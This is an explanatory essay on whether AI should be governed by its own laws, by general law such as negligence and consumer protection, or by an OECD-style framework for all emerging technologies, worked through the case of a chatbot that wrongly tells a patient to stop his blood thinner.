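# Should AI Have Its Own Governance Regime, or Come Under General Rules for Emerging Technologies?

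## What the choice is between

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions from the data they receive. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about how far AI should have rules of its own. Some would rely on existing law on carelessness, faulty products and fraud. Others would put AI under a common framework with other new technologies, such as genome editing and devices that read brain activity. A third group wants laws written for AI alone. People had similar arguments about railways, computers and the internet, and much of the current vocabulary comes from those earlier debates.

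One case shows how the options differ. A man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can safely stop for a few weeks. The chatbot's answer is yes. He stops and has a stroke.

A government that relies on general law would pass no new law to cover his case. General law here means the technology-neutral law already in force, which covers a conduct, use or harm whatever technology is involved. Examples are negligence, product liability, consumer protection, discrimination and computer misuse law. The man could sue the company for negligence, and would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused his stroke. If the court treated the chatbot as a product, he might have to prove a defect instead of a failure to take reasonable care. A consumer protection agency could step in if the company had advertised the chatbot as a source of reliable medical advice.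 The same laws would apply to a careless pharmacist or the maker of a faulty pill dispenser.

An emerging-technology framework is one set of principles, procedures or institutions meant to cover many new technologies, including AI. A body working under one might review health chatbots much as it reviews brain implants, by working out who could be harmed, consulting doctors and patients, and recommending conditions of use. Much of its output would probably be soft law, meaning recommendations, codes and standards that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce as law. A recommendation would not compensate the man, but the review might have helped him if it had caught the danger before he typed his question.

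An AI-specific regime consists of laws, standards or institutions that cover AI systems, AI models or AI developers in particular. Its rules are technology-specific, meaning they apply only because a named technology is involved. Such a regime could require the company to test the chatbot on medical questions before release, warn users about its limits and report the stroke to a regulator. Some duties might fall on a different company, the one that built the model the chatbot runs on.

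A country can adopt all of these at once, and a new AI statute rarely stops anyone from suing for negligence.

### Trigger, timing and enforcement

Whether a rule is "specific" involves three separate questions: what triggers it (a technology, a use or a harm), when it acts, and who enforces it. Before-the-fact rules impose duties such as testing or licensing before harm occurs, and after-the-fact rules provide remedies such as damages once it has. The answers to the three questions can be combined freely, as four rules that a legislature might apply to the chatbot show.

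| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes injury by carelessness must pay for it | Harm | After | Ordinary courts |
| Whoever sells a product for medical advice must test it first | Use | Before | Medical products regulator |
| A chatbot company must pay for injuries from its chatbot's advice, careless or not | Technology and harm | After | Ordinary courts |
| Developers of the largest AI models must test them and report the results | Technology | Before | New AI agency |

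The rule on chatbot injuries applies only to AI, but its enforcement is entirely general. The rule on products for medical advice doesn't mention AI, but it could burden the company more than many AI statutes would. Wanting testing before release therefore doesn't commit someone to supporting AI law, and a supporter of AI law may see no need for an AI agency.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that uses and impacts should trigger regulation, and that lawmakers should use technical features sparingly. Their argument starts from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. One such model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and each activity carries its own risks and often has its own existing rules. The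 activities share only the model's technical features, such as its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Regulators can measure those features easily, but the features are poor proxies for harm, and rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

However, the chatbot shows a difficulty with use as a trigger. The man used it for medical advice, but its maker may never have offered it for that purpose. A regulator would first have to decide whether a program that answers almost any question counts as a product for medical advice, and if so, what other uses it counts as a product for. A harm trigger avoids these questions, but it would not apply until after the stroke.

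The choice also arises in enforcement. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in trade without naming any technology. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that the Commission can therefore apply it to new technologies and business models without worrying about the limits of its jurisdiction. They also warn that an agency with this freedom may intervene in new markets too early, before there is evidence of a lasting problem.

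### What "technology-neutral" means

The preference for neutral rules has a history in telecommunications. Europe once had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks. By the end of the 1990s, telecommunications, media and information technology were converging, and separate rules made less and less sense. The European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002) put all transmission networks under a single framework and required national regulators to take the utmost account of neutrality, meaning that regulation should neither impose nor favour a type of technology. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read this as a principle that competition should decide which technologies succeed, without the state choosing in advance.

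Regulators applied the same technology-neutral competition test to every network but ended up treating the networks differently. They found that retail mobile services and fixed lines formed different markets, regulated the dominant fixed-line companies heavily, and left mobile operators mostly alone at the retail level. Maxwell and Bourreau observe that the common test often led to market definitions and remedies that were not themselves technology-neutral. For example, regulators might require the owner of a copper network to give rivals access without requiring the same of other kinds of network.

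As the phrase spread to other fields its meaning became looser. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that its advocates used it in divergent senses and questioned whether neutrality was as obviously good as they assumed. For AI it helps to keep three senses apart:

- equal treatment, so that the law does not favour one technology over a rival that does the same job;
- rules about effects, which fix a result and leave companies to choose the means;
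- wording that lasts, so that a statute still works after the technology has changed.

Different kinds of technological neutrality can conflict. Equal treatment sometimes requires a statute to name technologies. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) suggests that the law may reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited emails, because the costs differ. An AI statute can be neutral about methods if it sets a level of safety and lets developers decide how to reach it. But such rules work only if someone can measure the effect. Maxwell and Bourreau doubt that they suit cases where checking is difficult and failure very dangerous, such as nuclear power stations. General-purpose AI models are at least difficult to check, since, as Wang and colleagues explain, a model with no set task gives an evaluator no obvious target to test it against.

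Lasting wording is the hardest of the three to achieve. Bennett Moses gives the example of car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes shuts out any better braking system. A law that requires every car to stop within a certain distance in the wet treats all brakes fairly, but it would unfairly exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. The most general rule, based on the law's purpose, would be something like a duty on everyone to preserve human life. That duty would never become obsolete, but a car maker could not work out from it what to build. Bennett Moses advises drafting at the highest level of generality at which a rule still has practical effect. That level is high for competition law and usually much lower for machine safety.

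Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the same trade-off as one between durability and legal certainty, and proposes to manage it by mixing abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that statutes which name no technology still assume a particular one, and that the assumption becomes apparent only when a different technology arrives. The US Copyright Act of 1976 was meant to be neutral, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts. That work nonetheless argues that laws specific to new technologies are likely to do active harm.

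### Four ways in which new technology unsettles law

Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, require no legal change. Bennett Moses argues that legal problems arise when a technology makes new kinds of conduct possible, and that these problems take one or more of four forms.

People sometimes want a new rule because a technology brings dangers or benefits that no existing law addresses. Railways injured workers and concentrated economic power, and governments responded with special laws while also subsidising construction. Companies as well as worried citizens ask for new rules. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, notes that Google and the car industry pressed for new rules on self-driving vehicles, and describes the call for regulation as a reflex that tends to come before anyone has checked what existing law can do.

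Sometimes it is unclear how an old rule applies. After in vitro fertilisation, a rule that gives custody to a child's "mother" could mean the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether electricity could be stolen. Leenes explains that the court looked to the purpose of the theft provision, which was to protect an owner's assets, and held that electricity deserved that protection. The man with the stroke would face this kind of uncertainty too. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product or a service, and when a medical program injures someone, the answer can determine whether the victim must prove negligence.

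In other cases a rule clearly applies, but to the wrong things. Traffic laws in many US states make it an offence to leave a car unattended, and maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites both as gaps that automation has opened, but denies that AI requires replacing the law wholesale. A rule can also cover too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose impairments limit them now. As Bennett Moses read the case law in 2007, it might not protect a healthy worker dismissed over a genetic test result.

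Finally, a rule may become obsolete. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. When copying moved to the internet, the owners received nothing for it under the Act, because Congress had written it for the older equipment. This is the standard warning against technology-specific rules, though a technology-neutral rule can also become obsolete when the facts that justified it change.

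The four call for different institutions. A court can settle uncertainty, and can often correct a rule's scope by reading it in light of its purpose, but it cannot set up a testing programme. Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality is better understood as a property of a whole legal system, in which agencies update detailed rules, judges interpret laws according to their purpose, and law reform bodies watch for gaps. Part of that prescription is out of date because it relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024.

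### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then businesses and habits depend on the technology and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's remedies include keeping several technical options open, limiting how entrenched any one becomes, and preferring decisions that society can later reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than these remedies.

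Experience since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments have done well where a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. Regulators began cleaning up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, for example, but they caught up. Governments have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people behave, and diffuse capabilities that nobody can define well. The chatbot poses both kinds of risk. Doctors knew what happens to patients who stop taking blood thinners long before chatbots existed, but it is much harder to predict how many people will trust a chatbot about this, and what else they will trust it about.

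The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, who has done much to popularise the term, described it to ASU News as technology outrunning governance in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) gives the example of privacy rules, which drafters write for a version of information technology that is already out of date.

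The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem need different remedies, though some writers, including one in a post for the Technology Liberation Front (2018), treat them as the same. The dilemma is about knowledge, so a legislature would still face it even if it could pass a statute overnight. The pacing problem is about speed, and it can arise even when legislators understand the technology perfectly. Quicker instruments help with speed, which is Marchant's case for soft law in AI. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapts Churchill's remark about democracy and calls soft law possibly "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Quicker instruments do little about ignorance, for which a government needs information from developers and rules that it can easily revise. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has raised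 both difficulties at once. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

### The position in December 2026

The European Union has a statute written for AI, the AI Act, which includes additional duties for general-purpose models. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, though some states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those laws mostly cover developers of very large models and the gravest risks, so an American who had a stroke after following a chatbot's advice would usually still have to rely on general laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive advertising.

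## The case for relying on general law

Some lawyers think general law should cover the case of the man who had the stroke. They hold that the law should treat fraud and injury the same way whatever tool someone used, including AI. Some of them want legislatures to leave AI alone because they think existing law can already deal with the harm. Others think AI companies are getting away with breaking existing law, and want regulators, prosecutors and injured people to enforce it.

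### Existing law as a reason to legislate less

Lawyers who want less legislation often cite *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk by the US federal judge Frank Easterbrook (1996). He recalled a dean at the University of Chicago who was proud that the law school had no course called "The Law of the Horse". Many cases involve selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them, but a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Easterbrook thought that a special law of cyberspace would be just as shallow, and advised lawmakers to develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

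Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers knew enough to improve on general law, and expected his own knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date within five years. Courts had not even settled when a researcher could photocopy a journal article, though photocopiers were an old and simple technology. He thought that interest groups would distort whatever a legislature passed, and that the best course was usually to do nothing or, failing that, to carry on as before.

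Easterbrook did want the law to give people clearer property rights, in internet domain names for example, so that they could bargain with each other. Anyone could claim a famous name by registering it first, and in 1996 somebody mocked President Clinton's re-election campaign from what looked like the campaign's own address. In 1999 Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, which covers only domain names. The Act borrows its principles from trademark law, so it does little to refute Easterbrook, but Congress evidently thought trademark law alone was not enough.

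Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a longer argument of this kind about AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. It has four main premises:

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee how a technology will develop or how people will use it.
2. Large companies can influence special laws and can afford to comply with them, so these laws tend to protect them from smaller rivals.
3. Special laws are hard to change, so they stay in force after the technology has moved on.
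4. Courts can apply old principles to new facts, one case at a time.

Dickinson concludes that innovation should go ahead by default and that the law should respond when it causes harm.

The claim about foresight comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among millions of people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, a legislature would have to understand sensors and software, which is hard but possible. It would also have to know how much risk people in each town would accept for a quicker journey, and many of them don't know that until they have to choose. Dickinson points out that after at least a century of interest in moderate drinking, nobody can say for sure whether it is good or bad for people.

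Courts have a similar problem, because a jury deciding whether a chatbot's design was reasonable also has to weigh risks against benefits. Dickinson answers that a court does this after the event, when the facts are known and each side has a reason to argue its case well.

### Printing presses and elevators

Dickinson finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation across several centuries. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art", then demanded approval of new books and published an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid a law.

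These examples all involve ideas that somebody wanted to suppress. They are a good reason to worry about laws on what chatbots may say, but they are much less relevant to technology that injures people.

Dickinson's example of elevators is more apt. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 and then removed it because customers refused to ride in it. Courts handled accidents by applying the ordinary test of whether someone had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added their own rules, some of them silly. Many states prohibited people under eighteen from operating elevators that moved faster than 200 feet a minute. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

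However, the cases in Dickinson's footnotes show that general law could leave injured people without compensation. In 1880 a New York court rejected the claim of a man who had fallen into an elevator shaft, because he had no evidence of how the door had come to be open. In 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. American courts did not begin to abandon that requirement in earnest until 1916, in a case about a car wheel. Some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. General law did adapt to elevators, as Dickinson says, but too late to do much for people who fell down shafts in the 1880s.

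### Capture, ossification and a bad computer law

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control its regulators. The economist George Stigler thought this was the normal outcome, since a company has a great deal at stake in the rules for its industry and each voter has very little. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to it because officials have to ask the companies how the technology works.

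The example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators rushed through because they feared that voters would approve a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. Industry lobbyists helped soften the Act's wording, and large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the Act nonetheless expanded users' rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws. So capture made the law weaker than many voters wanted, but Californians still had more privacy rights than they would have had without it.

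Ossification means rules become harder to make or update over time. A US agency that wants to issue a rule has to analyse its costs, consult the public, satisfy reviewers elsewhere in government and prepare for lawsuits. Dickinson therefore thinks fast-moving fields need standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, more than detailed rules, such as a speed limit.

Dickinson's case study of a bad special law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into government computers. The Act made it an offence to access such a computer without authorisation or to "exceed" authorised access. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which soon meant almost any computer with an internet connection. Employers often barred staff from using work computers for private purposes, so on a broad reading of the Act,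 an employee who checked personal email at work had exceeded authorised access and committed a federal crime.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had permission to search a licence plate database but searched it for private reasons, against his department's policy. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only when they obtain information they are not entitled to obtain, and that their purpose does not matter.

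This is a failure, but it doesn't fit Dickinson's argument neatly. The trouble came from a vague phrase that prosecutors and judges could stretch, which is a typical weakness of the standards he recommends. Courts fixed the problem, as he would expect, but it took them 35 years. The Act is also now part of the general law that would apply to someone who used AI to break into a computer. Computers have become so common that a law about them no longer singles out a technology in any useful sense.

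Dickinson also warns that officials with wide discretion pursue unpopular targets, chase headlines and avoid offending future employers. Yet he relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act to deal with manipulative websites, and few laws give officials wider discretion than a ban on "unfair" practices. One of the studies he cites as evidence of political influence on regulators is about the Federal Trade Commission.

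The case for relying on general law is stronger for defamation. Chatbots sometimes falsely accuse real people of crimes. Defamation law has never required that a human compose the false statement, only that someone publish it with the necessary degree of fault. In 1983 a Georgia court upheld a claim against a telephone company that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The same reasoning would cover a company that learns its chatbot is producing libellous statements about someone and does nothing.

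### Rules that apply only to AI can favour the worse option

Opponents of AI legislation make two further arguments. The first is that AI is too hard to define in law. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls AI a marketing term that no legislature can usefully define. Colorado's 2024 statute on AI covers machine-based systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs that can influence their surroundings, and the article challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from that definition. A switch doesn't infer anything, but plenty of ordinary office software is much harder to exclude. The second argument is that the law already forbids killing people, whether with a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI.

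The other argument is that a law that burdens only AI will discourage people from using it even where it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. Brian Williamson, a telecoms consultant writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that AI usually competes with a human being or with older software. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he says, governments may need a surveillance law that applies whether people or machines run the databases. Governments similarly regulated railway safety rather than steam power, and those rules outlasted the steam engine.

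This is the best argument for neutral rules because it doesn't depend on governments being foolish or corrupt. It is strongest where AI does a job that people already do, such as reading X-rays or approving loans. It is weaker where AI does something nobody could do before, because there is no human alternative for the rule to favour.

### Existing law as a reason to enforce more

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, also wants AI to stay under ordinary law, but for the opposite reason. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies are the ones asking for special treatment. She says they want a new federal agency that deals only with AI, a federal bar on states enforcing their own laws (preemption), and immunity from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Each of these would exempt them from some part of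 the law that binds other companies.

Teachout's precedent is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that generally prevents people from suing an online platform over what its users post. She says Silicon Valley investors and executives spent thirty years getting used to the idea that a new technology gets its own rules, and that the AI companies grew out of the same culture. She overstates how much Section 230 blocked, since courts have allowed some claims about dangerous product design. But Dickinson agrees that Section 230 is a bad special law, because it protects a website from lawsuits that a bookshop or newspaper might face. People who want less regulation and people who want more enforcement can therefore both oppose an AI statute that limits liability.

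The request for antitrust immunity is the most contentious. Companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow down AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their stated reason has some basis, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, so a joint slowdown might be illegal even if every company had safety in mind. Teachout replies that companies can share safety information without immunity, and that a legal cartel would be much harder to sue. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

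Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, gives Teachout some support in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, where he finds that frontier companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety. But exchanging test results is easier to defend than agreeing not to train larger models, so an immunity might still matter for that kind of agreement even if it is unnecessary for exchanging results.

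Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, puts more weight on what officials could do now. In *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) interviewed her for NPR about an op-ed arguing that there were already plenty of laws to check the AI giants. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports her view that companies can be liable for releasing such products. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) recounts her statement that prosecutors need no new law to go after chief executives.

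Wright mentions a 1934 Supreme Court decision that outlawed a "race to the bottom" between competitors. This is almost certainly *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, about a company that sold penny sweets to children in packets that worked like a lottery. Rivals who disapproved had to copy the practice or lose business. The Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could ban it as an unfair method of competition, even though it was not a crime. An AI developer that skipped safety tests to release its model first would put careful rivals in much the same position.

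Such a case would be new, and the Commission would have to persuade a court that a precedent on penny sweets extends to AI safety testing. Even if it won, it could order the company to stop but usually could not fine it for a first violation of this kind. Criminal charges would be up to the Justice Department or state prosecutors. Still, the Commission could open an investigation immediately, whereas a new AI agency would first need an Act of Congress.

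### Harm that lawsuits cannot repair

The obvious weakness of liability is that someone has to be harmed first. Teachout replies that the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand, and that lawsuits have made cars safer, forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed, and led to rules, including those on seat belts and labels. This is a fair account of how liability can prevent harm, but with seat belts and labels it did so partly by leading to regulation.

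General law also has some tools for preventing harm. For example, a court can order a company to stop an activity that is about to cause serious harm. But someone has to bring the case and prove the danger, and the developer of an AI model has most of the evidence about it.

Catastrophe is a harder problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If a safety measure that removed the risk cost $1 billion, society would benefit from it, but the company would lose money by buying it. Bigger damages awards would make no difference, because the disaster would already bankrupt the company. If the disaster also stopped the courts from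 working, the company might not have to pay at all.

Teachout replies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can block a share offering if such a company hides a serious risk, and that if the company discloses the risk, investors will stay away and the product will never exist. But shareholders can lose only what they put in, so their calculation has the same flaw as the company's. Someone who thinks a company has a good chance of enormous profits and a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe may sensibly buy the shares. Teachout's own article opens with AI companies announcing that they may build products capable of mass destruction, and such announcements have not cut off their funding.

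Her argument about enforcement is stronger. A single federal regulator can be captured, or can lose interest after an election. Companies would find it much harder to win over all fifty state attorneys general and everyone with the right to sue. Having many enforcers also makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem early. But it doesn't solve the problem of the bankrupt company, since a hundred successful plaintiffs would only divide the same assets.

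Even for ordinary injuries, a plaintiff has to prove what went wrong. Dickinson admits that this is a serious difficulty. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause could be a programming choice, poor training data or an interaction between systems that nobody foresaw. He offers several ways out:

- Courts could leave the loss where it falls, and people could insure themselves against it.
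- Courts could hold companies strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove fault.
- Courts could use an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which they presume carelessness if an accident would not normally happen without it.
- Courts could adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis and treat an AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for everyone, human or machine, who does the same task.

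The doctrine of presumed carelessness has already helped plaintiffs in cases about machines. A federal court let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault. The doctrine would probably not help the man with the stroke, because even careful developers build chatbots that sometimes give wrong answers. Strict liability would help him more, but he would still have to show that the advice caused his stroke, and some patients have strokes even while taking blood thinners. A court could apply Diamantis's test only if somebody had counted how often chatbots and pharmacists give harmful advice. A single plaintiff cannot collect those figures, but a regulator could require companies to report them.

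### Liability as a substitute for regulation

In the autumn of 2026 some opponents of AI regulation began to praise liability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) says the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks were treating liability as a reason not to regulate, which doesn't follow, since aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, adds that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, verification and incident investigation.

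Marcus had the same argument with Senator Josh Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law does not fit some harms well, such as a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked whether he thought the courts would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways they would be, but three years later Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI statute. Hawley's proposal, a federal right to sue for harm from AI, would itself have been a law written for AI. By 2026, Marcus reports, he supported both liability and regulation.

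Marcus is right that support for liability is not an argument against regulation. That does not answer Dickinson, whose objections to regulation are capture, ignorance and rigidity, and would stand even if liability worked badly. But it is fair to ask anyone who offers liability as the alternative whether they will help make it work. Teachout thinks legislatures and courts have weakened liability over the years, and wants stronger rights to sue and better legal protection for whistleblowers. Someone who opposes both AI regulation and those changes is in practice asking for very little law of any kind.

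Neither Teachout nor Khan thinks existing law is enough. Teachout would pass additional safety laws. When AI leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves, Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies a proven failure and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She argues that officials can use existing law in the meantime.

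Other critics of the big technology companies think this approach will cause problems later. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. A government builds up "regulatory debt" when it keeps stretching laws written for other industries and purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rework those laws and create a new expert agency, although Teachout regards an agency for AI alone as one of the industry's own demands.

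Much of this disagreement depends on whether the new law would replace the old. After a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that he could not sue the manufacturer under New York law for a defective design, because the federal regulator had approved the device and federal law barred states from adding their own requirements. A licence for AI models could protect developers in the same way. Congress could prevent that by writing into the licensing law that approval is no defence to a lawsuit, and Teachout would then have much less reason to object to the licence.

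## The case for one framework covering all emerging technologies

Within a few decades, governments have had to decide what to do about genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and drones, and each time they built much of the oversight system from scratch. Supporters of an emerging-technology framework would keep one system in place and use it for AI as well. Courts would keep their current role, but someone would also be responsible for looking for problems before they led to lawsuits.

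### Problems that recur

The fullest official version of the argument is the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that drafts common standards. The framework lists questions that new technologies repeatedly raise, including how a government should weigh risks against benefits when it knows little about either, and who should deal with a product that falls under several regulators or crosses borders.

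Public trust is another recurring problem. Marchant and Wendell Wallach, then a bioethics scholar at Yale, argued in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that genetically modified food became a bitter subject partly because nobody separated the serious concerns, such as herbicide resistance, from the frivolous ones. Different technologies also involve choices that are hard to undo, such as altering an embryo's genes in a way that later generations inherit or publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download.

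New technologies also merge. The OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* describes how biologists increasingly combine engineering living things with using language models and laboratory robots. Suppose a company uses an AI model to design an enzyme and robots to make and test it. An AI regulator would see part of the risk and a biotechnology regulator another part, and possibly neither would be responsible for a danger that came only from the combination.

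A standing body could also apply lessons from one technology to the next. David Winickoff (2023) of the OECD argues that a general framework would let governments use common tools on recurring dilemmas. *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, a study of 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018, suggests that governments were not doing this. The documents' drafters often warned against regulating AI too soon because AI was uncertain and hard to define, but they hardly ever raised the same doubts about ethics codes, which they favored.

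The study draws six lessons from earlier technologies. Governments should involve the public and civil society as well as companies, do more than correct market failures, put benefits to society first, and cooperate across borders. They should also learn from computing ethics and from Responsible Innovation, an approach developed for earlier technologies. The study also warns that companies can take over forums meant to include everyone.

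People disagree about how far such lessons carry over. A 2016 European Parliament document, which the study quotes, considered AI too different for the internet and mobile phones to serve as a starting point. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate even compared with earlier emerging technologies, where governments had a mixed record. Officials can learn from failures, but a mixed record makes a weaker case for a standing body than a good record would.

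### What the OECD wants governments to do

Science ministers endorsed the framework in Paris in April 2024. China was not among the countries that did so, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy. The framework has five elements:

- Guiding values: governments should decide which values a technology ought to serve, starting with those that liberal democracies share, and build them into research funding, design and regulation.
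- Strategic intelligence: officials should scan for early signs of important technologies, judge how worrying each one is and whether the time is ripe to intervene, and think through several possible futures.
- Stakeholder engagement: governments should bring in scientists, companies and the public early, and stop vocal vested interests from dominating.
- Agile regulation: regulators should review rules in regular cycles, set outcomes and leave the methods open, use codes and standards alongside law, and try things out in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.
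- International cooperation: countries should pool evidence and develop common principles and technical standards.

### The health chatbot under the framework

*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) matches each of the five elements to work the OECD already does on AI. Its examples can be used to apply all five to the chatbot that told a man to stop taking his blood thinner, as if it had not yet hurt anyone and a health ministry had to decide what to do about it.

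The ministry would start with values, which it could take from the OECD's AI Principles. Adopted by 42 countries in 2019, these include human rights, privacy and transparency. But values can conflict. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will never give dangerous advice about them, but it will also turn away people who cannot get a doctor's appointment. The OECD wants the ministry to debate such conflicts openly but leaves it to decide which value takes priority.

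For intelligence, the ministry could use the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify incidents in the international press. Perset and colleagues admit that its coverage is probably incomplete and perhaps unrepresentative, because it relies on the media. A man who stops taking his tablets and has a stroke at home is unlikely to make the news. The chatbot's developer might be able to find the conversation, but the framework gives the ministry no power to demand it. The ministry could also draw on an OECD expert group's list of 38 possible future risks from AI and 66 possible responses.

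Next it would consult patients, doctors, pharmacists and the company. Their advice could improve the product. A pharmacist might point out that people often ask about stopping a blood thinner before a tooth extraction, and the testers would then know to try that question. But whoever runs a consultation usually makes the final decision.

The ministry might then set up a sandbox. These typically last about six months, during which regulators waive some rules for a company, advise it on others, and use the results to judge whether the law needs changing. Norway launched one in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data, and Singapore launched one in 2023 for generative AI. A health chatbot would fit poorly, because if no rule applies to it, the ministry has nothing to waive. A short trial also tends to miss rare harms. If one user in 10,000 is seriously harmed, a trial with 1,000 users has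 about a nine in ten chance of finding no case. Testers could instead put thousands of invented questions to the chatbot, but the ministry would still have to decide how many wrong answers were too many.

Finally, if the developer is abroad, the ministry needs help from other governments. The OECD's common definition of an AI incident helps countries compare reports, but it does not determine which country should investigate the developer.

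By this stage the ministry knows whom to ask, what evidence to look for, and how to test the product. It still has to decide whether the company may offer the chatbot, how often the chatbot may be wrong, and who pays if someone has a stroke.

### The framework in use

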